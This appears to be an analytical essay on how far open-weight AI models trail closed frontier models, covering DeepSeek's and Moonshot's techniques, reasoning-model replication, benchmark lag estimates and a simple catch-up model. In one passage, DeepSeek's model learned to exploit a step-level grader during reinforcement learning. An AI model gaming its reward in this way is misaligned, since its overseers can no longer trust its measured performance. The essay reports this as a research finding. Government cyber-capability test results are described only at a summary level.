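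Finally, the leaders would have to avoid using their extra time to go faster. Amodei's essay describes how AI companies put all the savings from more efficient training into smarter models. The leaders might likewise use a longer lead to speed up unless a law or an agreement prevented it. However, the case for export controls does not require the United States to race, and a critic of racing could support the controls for the same reason that Anthropic does.

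## The view that open developers would have reached this level anyway

The ratchet objection and Anthropic's defence of the lead both rest on the assumption that open developers gain a great deal from the companies ahead of them. Proponents of the third view reject this, arguing that the best open developers are strong researchers who draw on the same published science as everyone else.

Helen Toner, who leads the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board, supports part of this view. In her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), given at a hearing on Chinese theft of American technology, she called Chinese AI scientists and engineers "genuinely innovative". She warned senators against making policy as if Chinese advances came only from theft, and she thought it unlikely that distillation was the main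 reason Chinese companies keep up.

But Toner describes those companies as fast followers, and the other factors she means include illegitimate ones. She also points out that an algorithmic secret may be only a few sentences long, or even one. Such a short secret is easy to steal, but a good researcher may also be able to rediscover it easily.

### What followers have invented

DeepSeek's best-known invention in model design is multi-head latent attention. As a language model writes, it looks back over the earlier text. It stores two lists of numbers for every earlier token so that it doesn't have to recompute them: a key, which helps it find relevant tokens, and a value, which holds the information it takes from them. In a long document, these lists take up a lot of memory. Earlier remedies stored fewer of them, but *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) explains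 that this made models perform worse.

DeepSeek's method, introduced with its V2 model in 2024, compresses each token's keys and values into one short list, c:

c = W₁h  key = W₂c  value = W₃c

Here h is the model's internal representation of the token, and the three W's are grids of weights that the model learns in training. The model keeps only c and a small extra key that records the token's position, and can recover the rest from c. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), this method greatly reduces memory use while performing about as well as standard attention.

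DeepSeek also invented a reinforcement-learning method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which it published in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) seven months before OpenAI announced o1. Reinforcement learning needs some way to tell whether an attempt was better than expected. The usual method, PPO, trains a second network to predict the score, and that network is often about as large as the model itself. GRPO has the model answer the same question several times and compares each answer with the group:

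advantage = (answer's score − group's average score) ÷ group's standard deviation

Suppose 4 of 16 answers are right, with right answers scoring 1 and wrong ones 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes answers like the right ones more likely. DeepSeek later found that PPO came close to GRPO after careful tuning, so GRPO's main benefit is that it saves compute and effort. Other researchers adopted GRPO widely, which *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) attributes to its efficiency and to R1's success.

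Moonshot's Kimi Delta Attention addresses the same memory problem differently. Like related designs, it replaces the growing store of keys and values with a fixed-size memory. For each new token, the model checks what the memory would predict for that token's key and writes in a correction. It must also discard old information to make room for new. An earlier design, Gated DeltaNet, fades the whole memory at one rate, while Moonshot's version fades each feature at its own rate, so the model can keep some information while discarding the rest, as *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) explains.

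Researchers at MIT and the chipmaker NVIDIA developed Gated DeltaNet and published it openly. *The Query Knows What to Forget* (2026) cites Moonshot's 2025 design and a 2026 successor to Gated DeltaNet, also from NVIDIA. *Complex KDA* (2026), by researchers with European public funding, extends Moonshot's version. This is good evidence for the third view, since the exchange took place in public and would probably have continued however fast closed models advanced.

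Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers also now build products on Chinese open models. Lambert (2026) writes in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that Alibaba's Qwen has replaced Meta's Llama as the default model for research. This popularity shows that the models are good and easy to modify, but it is weak evidence of where their ideas came from.

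These three inventions mainly make models cheaper to train or run, which helps developers who are short of chips achieve more by themselves. It is less clear that such developers would have found the techniques that gave models new abilities, and reasoning is the best case for testing this.

### What OpenAI revealed about o1

OpenAI announced o1 on September 12, 2024, and disclosed in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to improve the model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before answering. The model had learned to notice mistakes, break problems into simpler steps and try another approach when one failed. Its accuracy rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think about each question.

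The size of the gain was clear from scores on the 2024 AIME, a competition for the best American high-school mathematicians. GPT-4o solved 12 percent of the problems on average, and o1 solved 74 percent.

OpenAI did not publish the algorithm, the training problems, the grading method or the amount of compute. It showed a few examples of o1-preview's reasoning, but otherwise gave users only summaries, partly for "competitive advantage". Observers had to guess at the rest, and CSET reported at the time that they thought OpenAI had trained the model on step-by-step reasoning written by people.

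An academic team that tried to reproduce o1 that autumn did not aim to match its performance, a goal that *O1 Replication Journey* (2024) calls extremely challenging with the information and resources available. Companies still moved quickly. By November, *O1 Replication Journey -- Part 2* (2024) compared seven attempts, including early reasoning models from DeepSeek and Moonshot.

### What DeepSeek had to work out

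DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 with a research model, R1-Zero, that is more informative for this dispute. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), R1-Zero was trained from DeepSeek's pretrained model, V3-Base, using only reinforcement learning. The company skipped the stage in which a model learns from example answers because the researchers suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover.

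During training, R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each question. A program rewarded correct final answers, running the code for programming tasks, and gave a further reward for putting the reasoning between set markers. The scoring did not favour any particular way of reasoning. Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's average accuracy on the AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Its answers grew much longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common.

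R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek had people and another model rewrite some of it into several thousand examples of readable reasoning. To make R1, it started with these examples and then alternated between reinforcement learning and training on examples. The paper compares the results with o1, using OpenAI's published figures because o1 was hard to access from mainland China.

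| Test | R1-Zero | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics (%) | 77.9 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science (%) | 75.8 | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| Codeforces, competitive programming (rating) | 1444 | 2029 | 2061 |
| SimpleQA, factual recall (%) | 30.3 | 30.1 | 47.0 |

DeepSeek used trial and error to answer several questions that OpenAI's announcement had left open. It tried rewarding each step of the reasoning, but found it hard to define a step or judge whether one was correct, and the model learned to exploit the grader. It tried a search method like the one in the Go program AlphaGo, but text offers far more possible moves than a board game. Its early models, with 7 billion and 16 billion weights, did not improve meaningfully on the AIME however long their answers became, but models with 32 billion or more did.

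R1-Zero shows that a developer could reach o1's level in mathematics without examples of o1's reasoning. DeepSeek reports that V3-Base's data ended in July 2024, before o1 came out. The data included web pages with many answers from older OpenAI models, which may have taught V3-Base something about working through problems. As a check, DeepSeek applied the same kind of training to Qwen2-Math-7B, a small mathematics model that Alibaba released the month before o1. The resulting model scored 22.3 percent on the AIME, compared with 7.9 percent for Alibaba's own instruction-trained version and 9.3 percent for GPT-4o. Its score is far below R1-Zero's, but the improvement is hard to explain as imitation of o1.

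None of this shows that DeepSeek would have run the experiment at the same time if o1 had not existed. DeepSeek had published GRPO in February 2024 and released V2, one of the models large enough for the method to work, in May. Yet it published no comparable result before OpenAI announced o1 in September. In *DeepSeekMath*, reinforcement learning had raised a small model's score on a set of competition problems only modestly, from 46.8 to 51.7 percent. A researcher seeing that result might reasonably have expected only a little more from further training, until OpenAI's announcement showed that much larger gains were possible.

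### What the training compute shows

Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Its speculative figure for o1 is 4 × 10²⁵, assuming that OpenAI started from GPT-4o and used relatively little compute for the later training. If both figures are right, DeepSeek got similar results in mathematics with about a tenth of the compute.

Pretraining accounts for most of R1's training compute. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active weight per token. V3-Base uses 37 billion of its weights for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so pretraining took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Turning V3-Base into R1 cost much less. DeepSeek puts the cost at $294,000, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour and excluding the base model and earlier experiments.

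A developer that goes second saves mainly on the experiments that come before the finished model is trained. These estimates cover only the training of the finished models, so the tenfold difference doesn't measure that saving. DeepSeek's efficient design probably explains much of the difference, and DeepSeek developed a good deal of that design itself.

The low cost also supports the third view because many laboratories could afford an experiment costing a few hundred thousand dollars once they had a strong enough base model, and one of them would probably have tried it eventually. Epoch AI has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced reasoning models within about two weeks of o1's announcement. If that is true, several companies were close to the idea, and o1 may have brought it forward by less than its fame suggests.

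### Why knowing that something works saves time

An announcement can help other laboratories even if it doesn't describe a method. Suppose a laboratory has ten plausible ways to improve reasoning, only one of them works, and each takes a month to test. Finding the one that works by trying them in random order would take 5.5 months on average. If a rival's announcement let the laboratory rule out five, the average would fall to three months.

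The laboratory also learns from the announcement that there is something to find. Without that knowledge, it might stop after three failures and use its chips for something else, in which case it would miss the answer seven times out of ten. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, because once one laboratory has made a breakthrough, others realise they can do it too and put serious effort into it.

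AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, offers a rare chance to observe this process because DeepMind gave hints about the method months before releasing it. In late 2020, AlphaFold 2 far outperformed every other entrant in the CASP14 competition. At the time, DeepMind disclosed only that the network took in sets of related protein sequences, used attention, and produced a three-dimensional structure directly.

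The next best method came from David Baker's group at the University of Washington. *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network* describes how the group, "intrigued by the DeepMind results", tried many different designs "in the absence of a published method". The first design improved considerably on the group's competition entry. The group then created RoseTTAFold by adding a part that worked on the structure in three dimensions.

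RoseTTAFold appeared in July 2021, on the same day as the full AlphaFold 2 paper. Epoch AI estimates from a published chart that it scored about 80 on a measure of structural accuracy, compared with 90 for AlphaFold 2. According to *Protein Structure Prediction until CASP15* (2022), a review of the field, the public description of AlphaFold strongly inspired RoseTTAFold.

Once DeepMind published the method and code, others could copy AlphaFold 2 much more closely. About a year later, academics released a reconstruction called OpenFold. *OpenProteinSet* (2023) reports a test on 90 protein domains, using a different measure of accuracy, in which OpenFold averaged 73.8 and AlphaFold 2 averaged 74.6. The difference is well within the margin of error.

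Baker's group was already among the best in the world but was well behind DeepMind until it saw what DeepMind had done, and then it made a large advance in seven months. That counts against the idea that strong followers would have got there at the same time anyway. It also shows that the group could do most of the remaining work itself, since it had no detailed instructions to follow and, by Epoch AI's estimate, used about half as much compute.

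OpenAI disclosed less about o1's design than DeepMind had about AlphaFold 2's, yet DeepSeek came closer to matching o1 than others had come to matching AlphaFold 2. This is probably because the method behind o1 turned out to be simple. A technique with many interdependent parts would be harder to rebuild from an announcement.

### Whether ideas flow both ways

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, from April 2026, considers whether developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute can make up the difference by inventing or copying better methods. It cites DeepSeek's latent attention and GRPO as signs of great research taste, and accepts that a shortage of chips pushes developers towards more efficient and riskier ideas. But it points out that Google and OpenAI produced many of the most notable innovations, including modern language models, reasoning models and scaling laws (which predict how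 performance improves with compute). Testing whether an idea still works in a large model takes a lot of compute, and rich companies can also pay more for researchers.

Epoch AI points out that it was the rich companies that developed these ideas, even if nobody needed enormous resources to think of them. The list is short, and such lists tend to favour innovations that somebody had the compute to demonstrate. Still, it is hard to name an open developer's invention that changed what models could do as much as reasoning did. Lambert thinks open models could overtake closed ones only through a fundamental innovation, such as one that made training a hundred times cheaper.

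Epoch AI also argues that copying helps both sides. Leaders read the academic literature and can study open models freely, and researchers move between leading and following companies. Epoch AI doubts that followers benefit enough more from copying to offset a tenfold shortage of compute. Even if a follower understood a new technique immediately, it would need perhaps three months for a new training run, during which the leaders would advance further. MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so copying has not removed their need to find out what works.

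That argument is about who wins the race, and it has different implications for how capable open models become. If both sides adopt the same technique, the gap between them may stay the same, but both sides' models improve. Two-way exchange can even strengthen the effect of racing on open models, because a leader that uses DeepSeek's published methods may advance faster and then reveal something new for DeepSeek to follow.

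However, followers also learn from one another, which makes them less dependent on the leaders. Lambert describes how Chinese laboratories build on one another's published ideas, so useful methods spread quickly between them. If the American leaders slowed down, each Chinese developer could still learn from several other capable Chinese laboratories. An estimate that treats the followers as one isolated laboratory will therefore overstate how much they need the leaders.

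### Later, different or never

The claim that open developers would have reached this level anyway is incomplete without a date. DMMF began an online discussion by questioning the common claim that China would build AGI if Western laboratories stopped. One person replied that China very likely could not do so in a year but probably could if left alone for a century. Whether open models would have reached today's level likewise depends on the time allowed. Without the leaders' racing, they might have reached it later, developed a different mix of abilities, or never reached it.

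Open developers would very likely have reached this level eventually. Reinforcement learning for reasoning was cheap, it worked on models from two different companies, and DeepSeek already had the main algorithm. Many groups were interested in the problem.

Although the evidence is thin, open developers could plausibly have reached a different mix of strengths, and to some extent they have. DeepSeek and Moonshot have put much of their ingenuity into saving memory and compute, and R1 matched o1 in mathematics while knowing far fewer facts. With less to imitate, open developers might have gone further in this direction and produced cheaper models with narrower strengths. However, the leaders have also shown which abilities customers will pay for, and rivals would probably have worked on these once somebody had found the demand.

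The evidence best supports the view that open models would have reached a similar level anyway, but later. With RoseTTAFold, a strong group advanced quickly after a leader had shown what was possible, and R1 fits the same pattern. Neither case shows how long the delay would have been. DeepSeek's four months don't indicate this, because it already had OpenAI's example. For reasoning, a delay of several months to a year or two seems reasonable, but this is a guess.

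How much later open models would have reached this level without the leaders' example also depends on whether discoveries build on one another. If followers could have pursued several breakthroughs at once, the total delay might have been little more than the longest single delay. If each breakthrough had to come before anyone could look for the next, the delays would have added up.

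## How far open models have trailed closed ones

Researchers can measure how far open developers have trailed the leaders, though how far they would have got without the leaders is partly guesswork. For open models released since the start of 2025, estimates of the lag range from about one month to about ten. Most of that variation comes from the choice of test, and some from how people count the time.

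### Counting the days

Researchers measure the time lag by choosing a test score and counting the days between the release of the first closed model to reach it and the release of the first open one. OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1, on September 12, 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025. If those were the first closed and first open models to reach a given score, the lag at that score was 130 days.

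The lag also grows between releases. Raschka calculates that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at release and 93 days behind by December 3, because 29 days had passed without a better open model. The next record-setting open model will reduce the lag again, so a graph of the lag has a sawtooth pattern.

The lag is lowest on the day a new open leader is released, so measuring only on release days understates the average. Suppose every new open leader arrives 60 days behind and holds its place for 90 days. The lag then climbs from 60 to 150 days before it drops, and its average over time is 105. Both 60 and 105 days can therefore be correct figures for the same models, depending on whether the lag is measured at release or averaged.

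### Looking back and looking ahead

These are backward-looking lags, meaning that they give the age of the level open models have reached now. The forward-looking lag is the time open models will take to reach the level of today's best closed model. It is more useful to anyone preparing for what open models will soon do, but it is a forecast. As a rough guide:

backward lag = capability gap ÷ leader's recent pace

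forward lag = capability gap ÷ follower's future pace

If the follower trails by 8 points and the leader gained its last 8 points in four months, the backward lag is four months. If the follower gains one point a month, it will need eight months to reach the leader's current score. The two lags are equal if the follower gains those 8 points as fast as the leader did.

The two measures diverge when the leader speeds up and the follower does not. When a leader releases a much stronger model, the backward lag doesn't change that day, because the release doesn't alter when the leader reached the follower's current level. But the distance the follower still has to cover grows.

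The pseudonymous writer scaling01 (2026) estimated two lags in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, after Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, K3 scored between two closed models that were 4.4 and 5.3 months old. scaling01 also extended the trend lines of Chinese developers to the estimated score of Claude Mythos Preview, from April. Moonshot's trend line reaches that score 8.6 months after Mythos Preview came out, and the line for Chinese models as a whole reaches it after 11 months.

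Later releases suggest that these forecasts were somewhat too long. By scaling01's estimates, Mythos Preview was only about a point better than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June. Raschka's figures imply that Kimi K3.1 Pro had overtaken Fable 5 by the time Kimi's weights came out in November, seven months after Mythos Preview. The comparison is rough because Raschka used a different index.

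A backward lag can miss a recent jump in ability, as it did with hacking. In February 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its November 2025 estimate of eight months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. When AISI later measured how far open models trailed, the closed models that open models matched all predated this jump.

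### Averages over many tests

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open models had trailed closed ones by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. Its headline gave the lag as three months. Epoch AI measured the lag as the time between a closed model reaching a given score on its index and an open model matching it. The average gap between the best closed and best open scores at any one time was 7 points, with an interval of 0 to 14.

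Those averages combine gaps of very different lengths. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to match GPT-4. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B briefly matched the best closed model on this index, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024.

For its 2026 estimate, Epoch AI took the best open model available on each day from January 1 to May 28 and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model had not been significantly better. The average lag was the four months given earlier, and the average capability gap was 8 points, with an interval of 7 to 11.

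The estimated lag depends heavily on how "significantly better" is defined. Epoch AI re-estimated the scores many times from resampled test results and counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher than the closed model in at least 5 percent of the resamples. This rule favors open models, because noisy scores make a slightly weaker model look tied. If Epoch AI had required the best estimate of the open model's score to be higher than the closed model's, the lag would have been six months.

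Four months is within the error range of the earlier figure, and Epoch AI also changed how it calculated the average. The two numbers are therefore weak evidence that the lag has grown.

The 17-benchmark analysis mentioned earlier set a series of thresholds on each test, usually five percentage points apart, instead of combining the scores into one. It measured how long open models took to cross each threshold after a closed model had, which gave about 110 separate lags. The lag was 4 to 6 months on the nine public tests and 8 to 10 months on the eight private ones, whose questions developers cannot look up. On both sets of tests, the lag had grown since January 2025.

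Raschka measured individual releases on the Progress Index, which is meant for comparing models over time. Each lag below ends on the day the model's weights became public.

| Open-weight model | Weights published | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 days |
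| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 175 days |

Ergo was never the leading open model, so its 175-day lag shows how far American open developers trail closed ones but is weak evidence about the best model anyone can download. The other four lags range from two to just over four months, with no obvious trend.

### Whether followers are catching up faster

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that the time open models take to catch up with closed ones has halved with each era of AI. They divide language model history into three eras: early scaling, reasoning, and agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools). They use different tests for each era because developers eventually master any test, and it then no longer separates good models from better ones. Within each era, they set the best result on each test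 to 100, score the other models relative to it, and average each model's scores across the tests.

In the reasoning era, R1 scored 12.1 points below o1 on these tests. DeepSeek's May 2025 update of R1 closed that gap 8.5 months after o1-preview appeared. In the agent era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six. If the lag had halved with each era from the start, it would have been about 17 months in the first.

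Three eras provide very few data points for a trend, and the result depends on which closed model marks the start of each era and which tests represent it. By Raschka's count, R1 matched a closed model after 130 days, while Cloutier and colleagues found that DeepSeek took twice as long to match the same line of OpenAI models. Their measure tracks only how long the first breakthrough of an era goes unmatched. By the time a follower matches it, the leaders have usually released something better. In the latest era, they did this every 51 days on average.

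*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found a shrinking lag on the Intelligence Index, a popular ranking of current models. In a snapshot from June 2026, it identified 23 open models that had each beaten every open model before them. Among these, the lag was widest for DeepSeek's V3 in December 2024, at 9.8 months, and narrowest for DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, at 2.2 months. The 17-benchmark analysis, by contrast, found the narrowest lag in January 2025, only weeks after the widest lag on the index. R1's release that January explains part of the contradiction. The index also scored old models on the hard tests of 2026, which makes rankings of the earliest models especially noisy.

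Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, fitted a straight line to the shrinking lag on the same index and extended it until it reached zero, on December 3, 2026. Dborin did not take this projection very seriously, and repeated the exercise on 18 tests that feed into such rankings. The average lag across all 18 was almost flat, at just under five months. By chance, December 3 was also the day Raschka found the best open model 93 days behind.

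### Government tests of hacking ability

The clearest official evidence that the lag is narrowing concerns cyberattacks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports tests on 70 short tasks and on a group of simulated networks. The short tasks range from work for someone with no security background to work for an expert with ten years' experience. On the simulated networks, the model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. The attack on one network, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

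GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On "The Last Ones", a simulated network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI therefore estimates the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 for the open models it tested through most of 2025. It gives less weight to the simulated networks because there are few of them. It also thinks its tests slightly understate what open models can do, since it did not try to get the best performance out of them.

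The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 reached step 17 of the simulated attack on average, up from step 11 for GLM-5.2 only a month earlier. The most capable American models were still well ahead, averaging 28.5 steps. K3 finished the attack in one attempt out of ten, while the best closed models finished it in six or seven.

The difference was larger in a test of writing exploits for 41 real flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, in which the attacker can run any program on the target. The best closed models achieved this on 20 flaws on average, and K3 on none. The closed models ran with their usual safeguards switched off, so the comparison measures their capabilities rather than what the public can get from them.

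### Why one model can be two months behind or eight

DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, is the best example of how much the measured gap depends on the test, because so many people measured it. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, ran it on nine tests, two of which used unpublished questions, in five fields.

CAISI combined the results using item response theory, a method that exam designers developed to compare students and questions together. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that

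chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. The method finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. On CAISI's rescaled version, each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 Pro scored 800. On a task that V4 Pro would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would therefore succeed about 93 percent of the time.

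| How testers measured DeepSeek V4 Pro | Closed model of similar ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Tests that DeepSeek chose and reported | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | about 2 months |
| Intelligence Index, as yaroslavvb used it | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 months |
| AISI's short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| CAISI's nine tests | GPT-5 | about 8 months |

Some of this spread comes from saturated tests, on which the best models all score close to the maximum. V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored 96 percent on problems from a Princeton mathematics competition, which would suggest no lag. But on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles whose questions are not public, V4 Pro scored 46 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 79 percent. A combined index that contains many saturated tests will therefore show a short lag.

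Developers can also tune their models to public tests without training on the answers, by running reinforcement learning on practice tasks that closely resemble the questions. Epoch AI thinks open developers do this more aggressively than closed ones, and gives this as a reason why its four-month estimate of the gap may be too low. CAISI's results fit that explanation, since V4 Pro did worst on tests that DeepSeek had not reported. CAISI had committed to its list of tests in advance, so it could not have chosen them because V4 Pro did badly on them.

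Private tests can overstate the gap. Researchers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese open models through outside hosting companies, where a faulty setup can make a model perform slightly worse than it should. CAISI guarded against this by running V4 Pro itself and reproducing one of DeepSeek's published scores. I would give CAISI's figure of eight months more weight than DeepSeek's figure of two, though CAISI compares countries, so its figure is for the best Chinese model rather than open models in general.

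Kimi K3 got similarly mixed results. The day after Moonshot announced it, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at building web pages. On the Intelligence Index, scaling01 found it only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind, about a quarter of the lag on Epoch AI's index. Agent tasks and short coding problems made up 58 percent of the Intelligence Index at the time, and Kimi K3 was strong at both. In Epoch AI's test of very hard mathematics, it trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

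### The October 2026 change of index

A few months later, in late October, Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, which ranked above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). Days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the Intelligence Index as described earlier, and tests with private questions or answers now make up 60 percent of it.

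The gap between the best closed and best open model widened from 3 points to 12 within a few days because the tests changed. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, GPT-6 Astra had 57, and K3.1 Pro, the best open model, had 46. The new tests revealed, or gave more weight to, things that closed models already did better.

By early December, K3.1 Pro scored 47 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, a gap of 18 points, this time mostly because of new closed models. 祁 thinks the revised index is reasonable because long software and research tasks are now a better measure of a model than knowledge questions. That seems right for judging the best models, but it means the old and new scores shouldn't be combined into a single trend.

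An 18-point gap is consistent with Raschka's 93-day figure, which comes from the same testing company, if the frontier has been rising quickly, because a three-month lead can then amount to many points. The two figures also come from different indexes, and a point on one is not equivalent to a point on the other.

### Models that stay inside the company

All these lags are measured from the day a closed model was released, but its developer had it earlier. Anthropic's staff could use a version of Mythos Preview starting on February 24, 2026, according to scaling01, but the public didn't get the comparable Fable 5 until June. Counting from February would add about three and a half months to the lag of any open model that matches Fable 5. Open developers also have unreleased models but seem to hold them for less time. Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro 12 days after announcing it.

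The delay between training and release makes the true lag longer than the published one, but it may not explain why the lag changes. Cloutier and colleagues point out that OpenAI waited 218 days after training GPT-4 to release it, compared with the 114 days they estimate for the model behind Fable 5. If leading developers have always held models back for similar periods, the published lag is too short by roughly the same amount every year.

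In July, scaling01 suspected that American companies were holding back more than usual because the law on releases was uncertain, and expected open models' apparent catch-up to disappear once Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 came out. The gap did widen on the revised Intelligence Index, but an open model matched Fable 5.1 on the Progress Index in 64 days.

### How constant the lag has been

Open models' average lag behind closed ones has stayed nearly constant. Epoch AI's average changed by half a month between its 2025 and 2026 studies, and Dborin's average over 18 tests hardly changed in two years. But the average is a poor guide to any particular month, because the best open model has been anywhere from level with the frontier to more than a year behind it, depending on the date and the test.

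Reported trends also conflict. The lag has grown since early 2025 on the 17 benchmarks, halved with each era on SemiAnalysis's tests, and narrowed on AISI's cyber tasks. I don't think any of these results is strong enough to outweigh the others. AISI's measurement is the most careful of the three, but it covers only one skill, and AISI says it is uncertain whether the gap will change.

Open models have stayed several months behind closed ones, probably four to six on public tests and about eight on private ones, with no trend that holds across methods. The private figure is likely more accurate for difficult work. Open models have not caught up permanently on any broad measure, and since 2025 the backward-looking lag has not reached a year on any of the measures above. The lag is stable only when measured in time, and a constant lag in months lets the capability of open models rise as fast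 as the frontier did a few months earlier.

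## What a steady time lag implies when the leader speeds up

If open models always trailed closed ones by the same number of months, a short equation would give the open level at any time:

O(t) = F(t − L)

F is the capability of the best closed model, O is the capability level of open models and L is the lag. This simplified illustration shows what would happen if the leaders sped up and the lag stayed the same. In reality, the lag varies and capability does not rise in a straight line.

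Suppose the frontier rises by 2 points a month on some scale of capability and open models trail by 4 months, which puts them 8 points behind. If the leaders speed up to 3 points a month and the lag stays at 4 months, the gap grows to 12 points. Open models would still reach a dangerous ability 30 points above today's frontier sooner, in 14 months instead of 19.

| Frontier growth | Closed models reach it | Open models reach it | Warning time | Capability gap |
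|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points a month | month 15 | month 19 | 4 months | 8 points |
| 3 points a month | month 10 | month 14 | 4 months | 12 points |

The leaders' advantage in points has grown by half, yet anyone can download the dangerous ability five months sooner. Defenders still have four months to prepare for each new ability, from the first closed model that has it to the first open one. But new abilities arrive faster, so defenders have to prepare for more of them at once.

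The ratchet objection is strongest if open models stay four months behind when the leaders speed up, because open models then reach each capability level earlier by exactly as much as the leaders do. A steady lag recorded while the leaders advanced at a steady speed does not establish that the lag would stay the same if the leaders sped up.

### When followers also make progress of their own

Gan's equation, introduced earlier, lets followers advance partly by themselves. Write a for the follower's own pace in points a month, and b for the fraction of the gap it closes each month by learning from the leader:

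O′ = a + b(F − O)

O′ is the open level's gain per month. If the frontier grows by v points a month, and v is larger than a, the gap settles where the follower gains v points a month too:

settled gap = (v − a) ÷ b

settled lag = settled gap ÷ v

Three imaginary followers differ in how much they depend on the leader. The first depends on it entirely (a = 0, b = 0.25), the second makes half its progress alone (a = 1, b = 0.125), and the third is mostly independent (a = 1.9, b = 0.0125). When the leader moves at 2 points a month, all three settle 8 points, or 4 months, behind. The table shows what happens if the leader then speeds up to 3 points a month.

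| Follower | Initial share of progress from catching up | New settled gap | New settled lag | Month in which the dangerous ability becomes open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependent | 100% | 12 points | 4 months | 14.0 |
| Half-dependent | 50% | 16 points | 5.3 months | 14.9 |
| Mostly independent | 5% | 88 points | 29 months | 18.1 |

Without the speed-up, the ability would reach open models in month 19 in every case. The speed-up brings that date forward by five months if the follower is dependent, by about four if it is half-dependent, and by less than one if it is mostly independent.

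Statisticians call this an identification problem, because several different causes would produce the same data. While the leader keeps a steady pace, these followers all show the same gap and the same lag, so someone who measured them only then could not tell how much any of them relied on the leader. A stable lag is therefore compatible with both the ratchet objection and the view that open developers would have reached this level anyway. A change in the leader's speed can distinguish between the two.

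The half-dependent follower also shows how both sides of the dispute could be partly right. When the leader speeds up, its warning time rises from four months to almost five for the dangerous ability and settles at 5.3 months for later ones, but the public still gets the dangerous ability four months sooner. Whether speeding up is worthwhile depends on what people do with the extra warning time.

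The equation favours the ratchet in one respect. If b is even slightly above zero, the follower eventually moves as fast as the leader, however fast that is. This takes many years for the mostly independent follower, so it matters little in practice. The others match the leader's speed within a year or two, and the equation does not account for whether they have enough chips to do so.

### How long the test takes

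Six months after the speed-up, the gap would be 11.1 points for the dependent follower, 12.2 for the half-dependent one and 13.8 for the mostly independent one. Their lags would be 3.7, 4.1 and 4.6 months. Since each score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index is uncertain by several points, nobody could reliably tell these followers apart so soon. After a year the gaps would be 11.8, 14.2 and 19.1 points, which would make the followers easier to tell apart.

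The test also requires that the follower's own pace stay the same. If v and a both double, the settled gap doubles but the lag does not change. A discovery that helped everyone equally, or a wave of investment on both sides, would therefore look just like dependence.

### A leader that followers cannot keep up with

Followers probably have a maximum speed c, set largely by their chips, so O′ cannot exceed c however far ahead the leader is. If the leader's speed v is greater than c, the gap widens by v − c every month without limit, while the open level rises at c.

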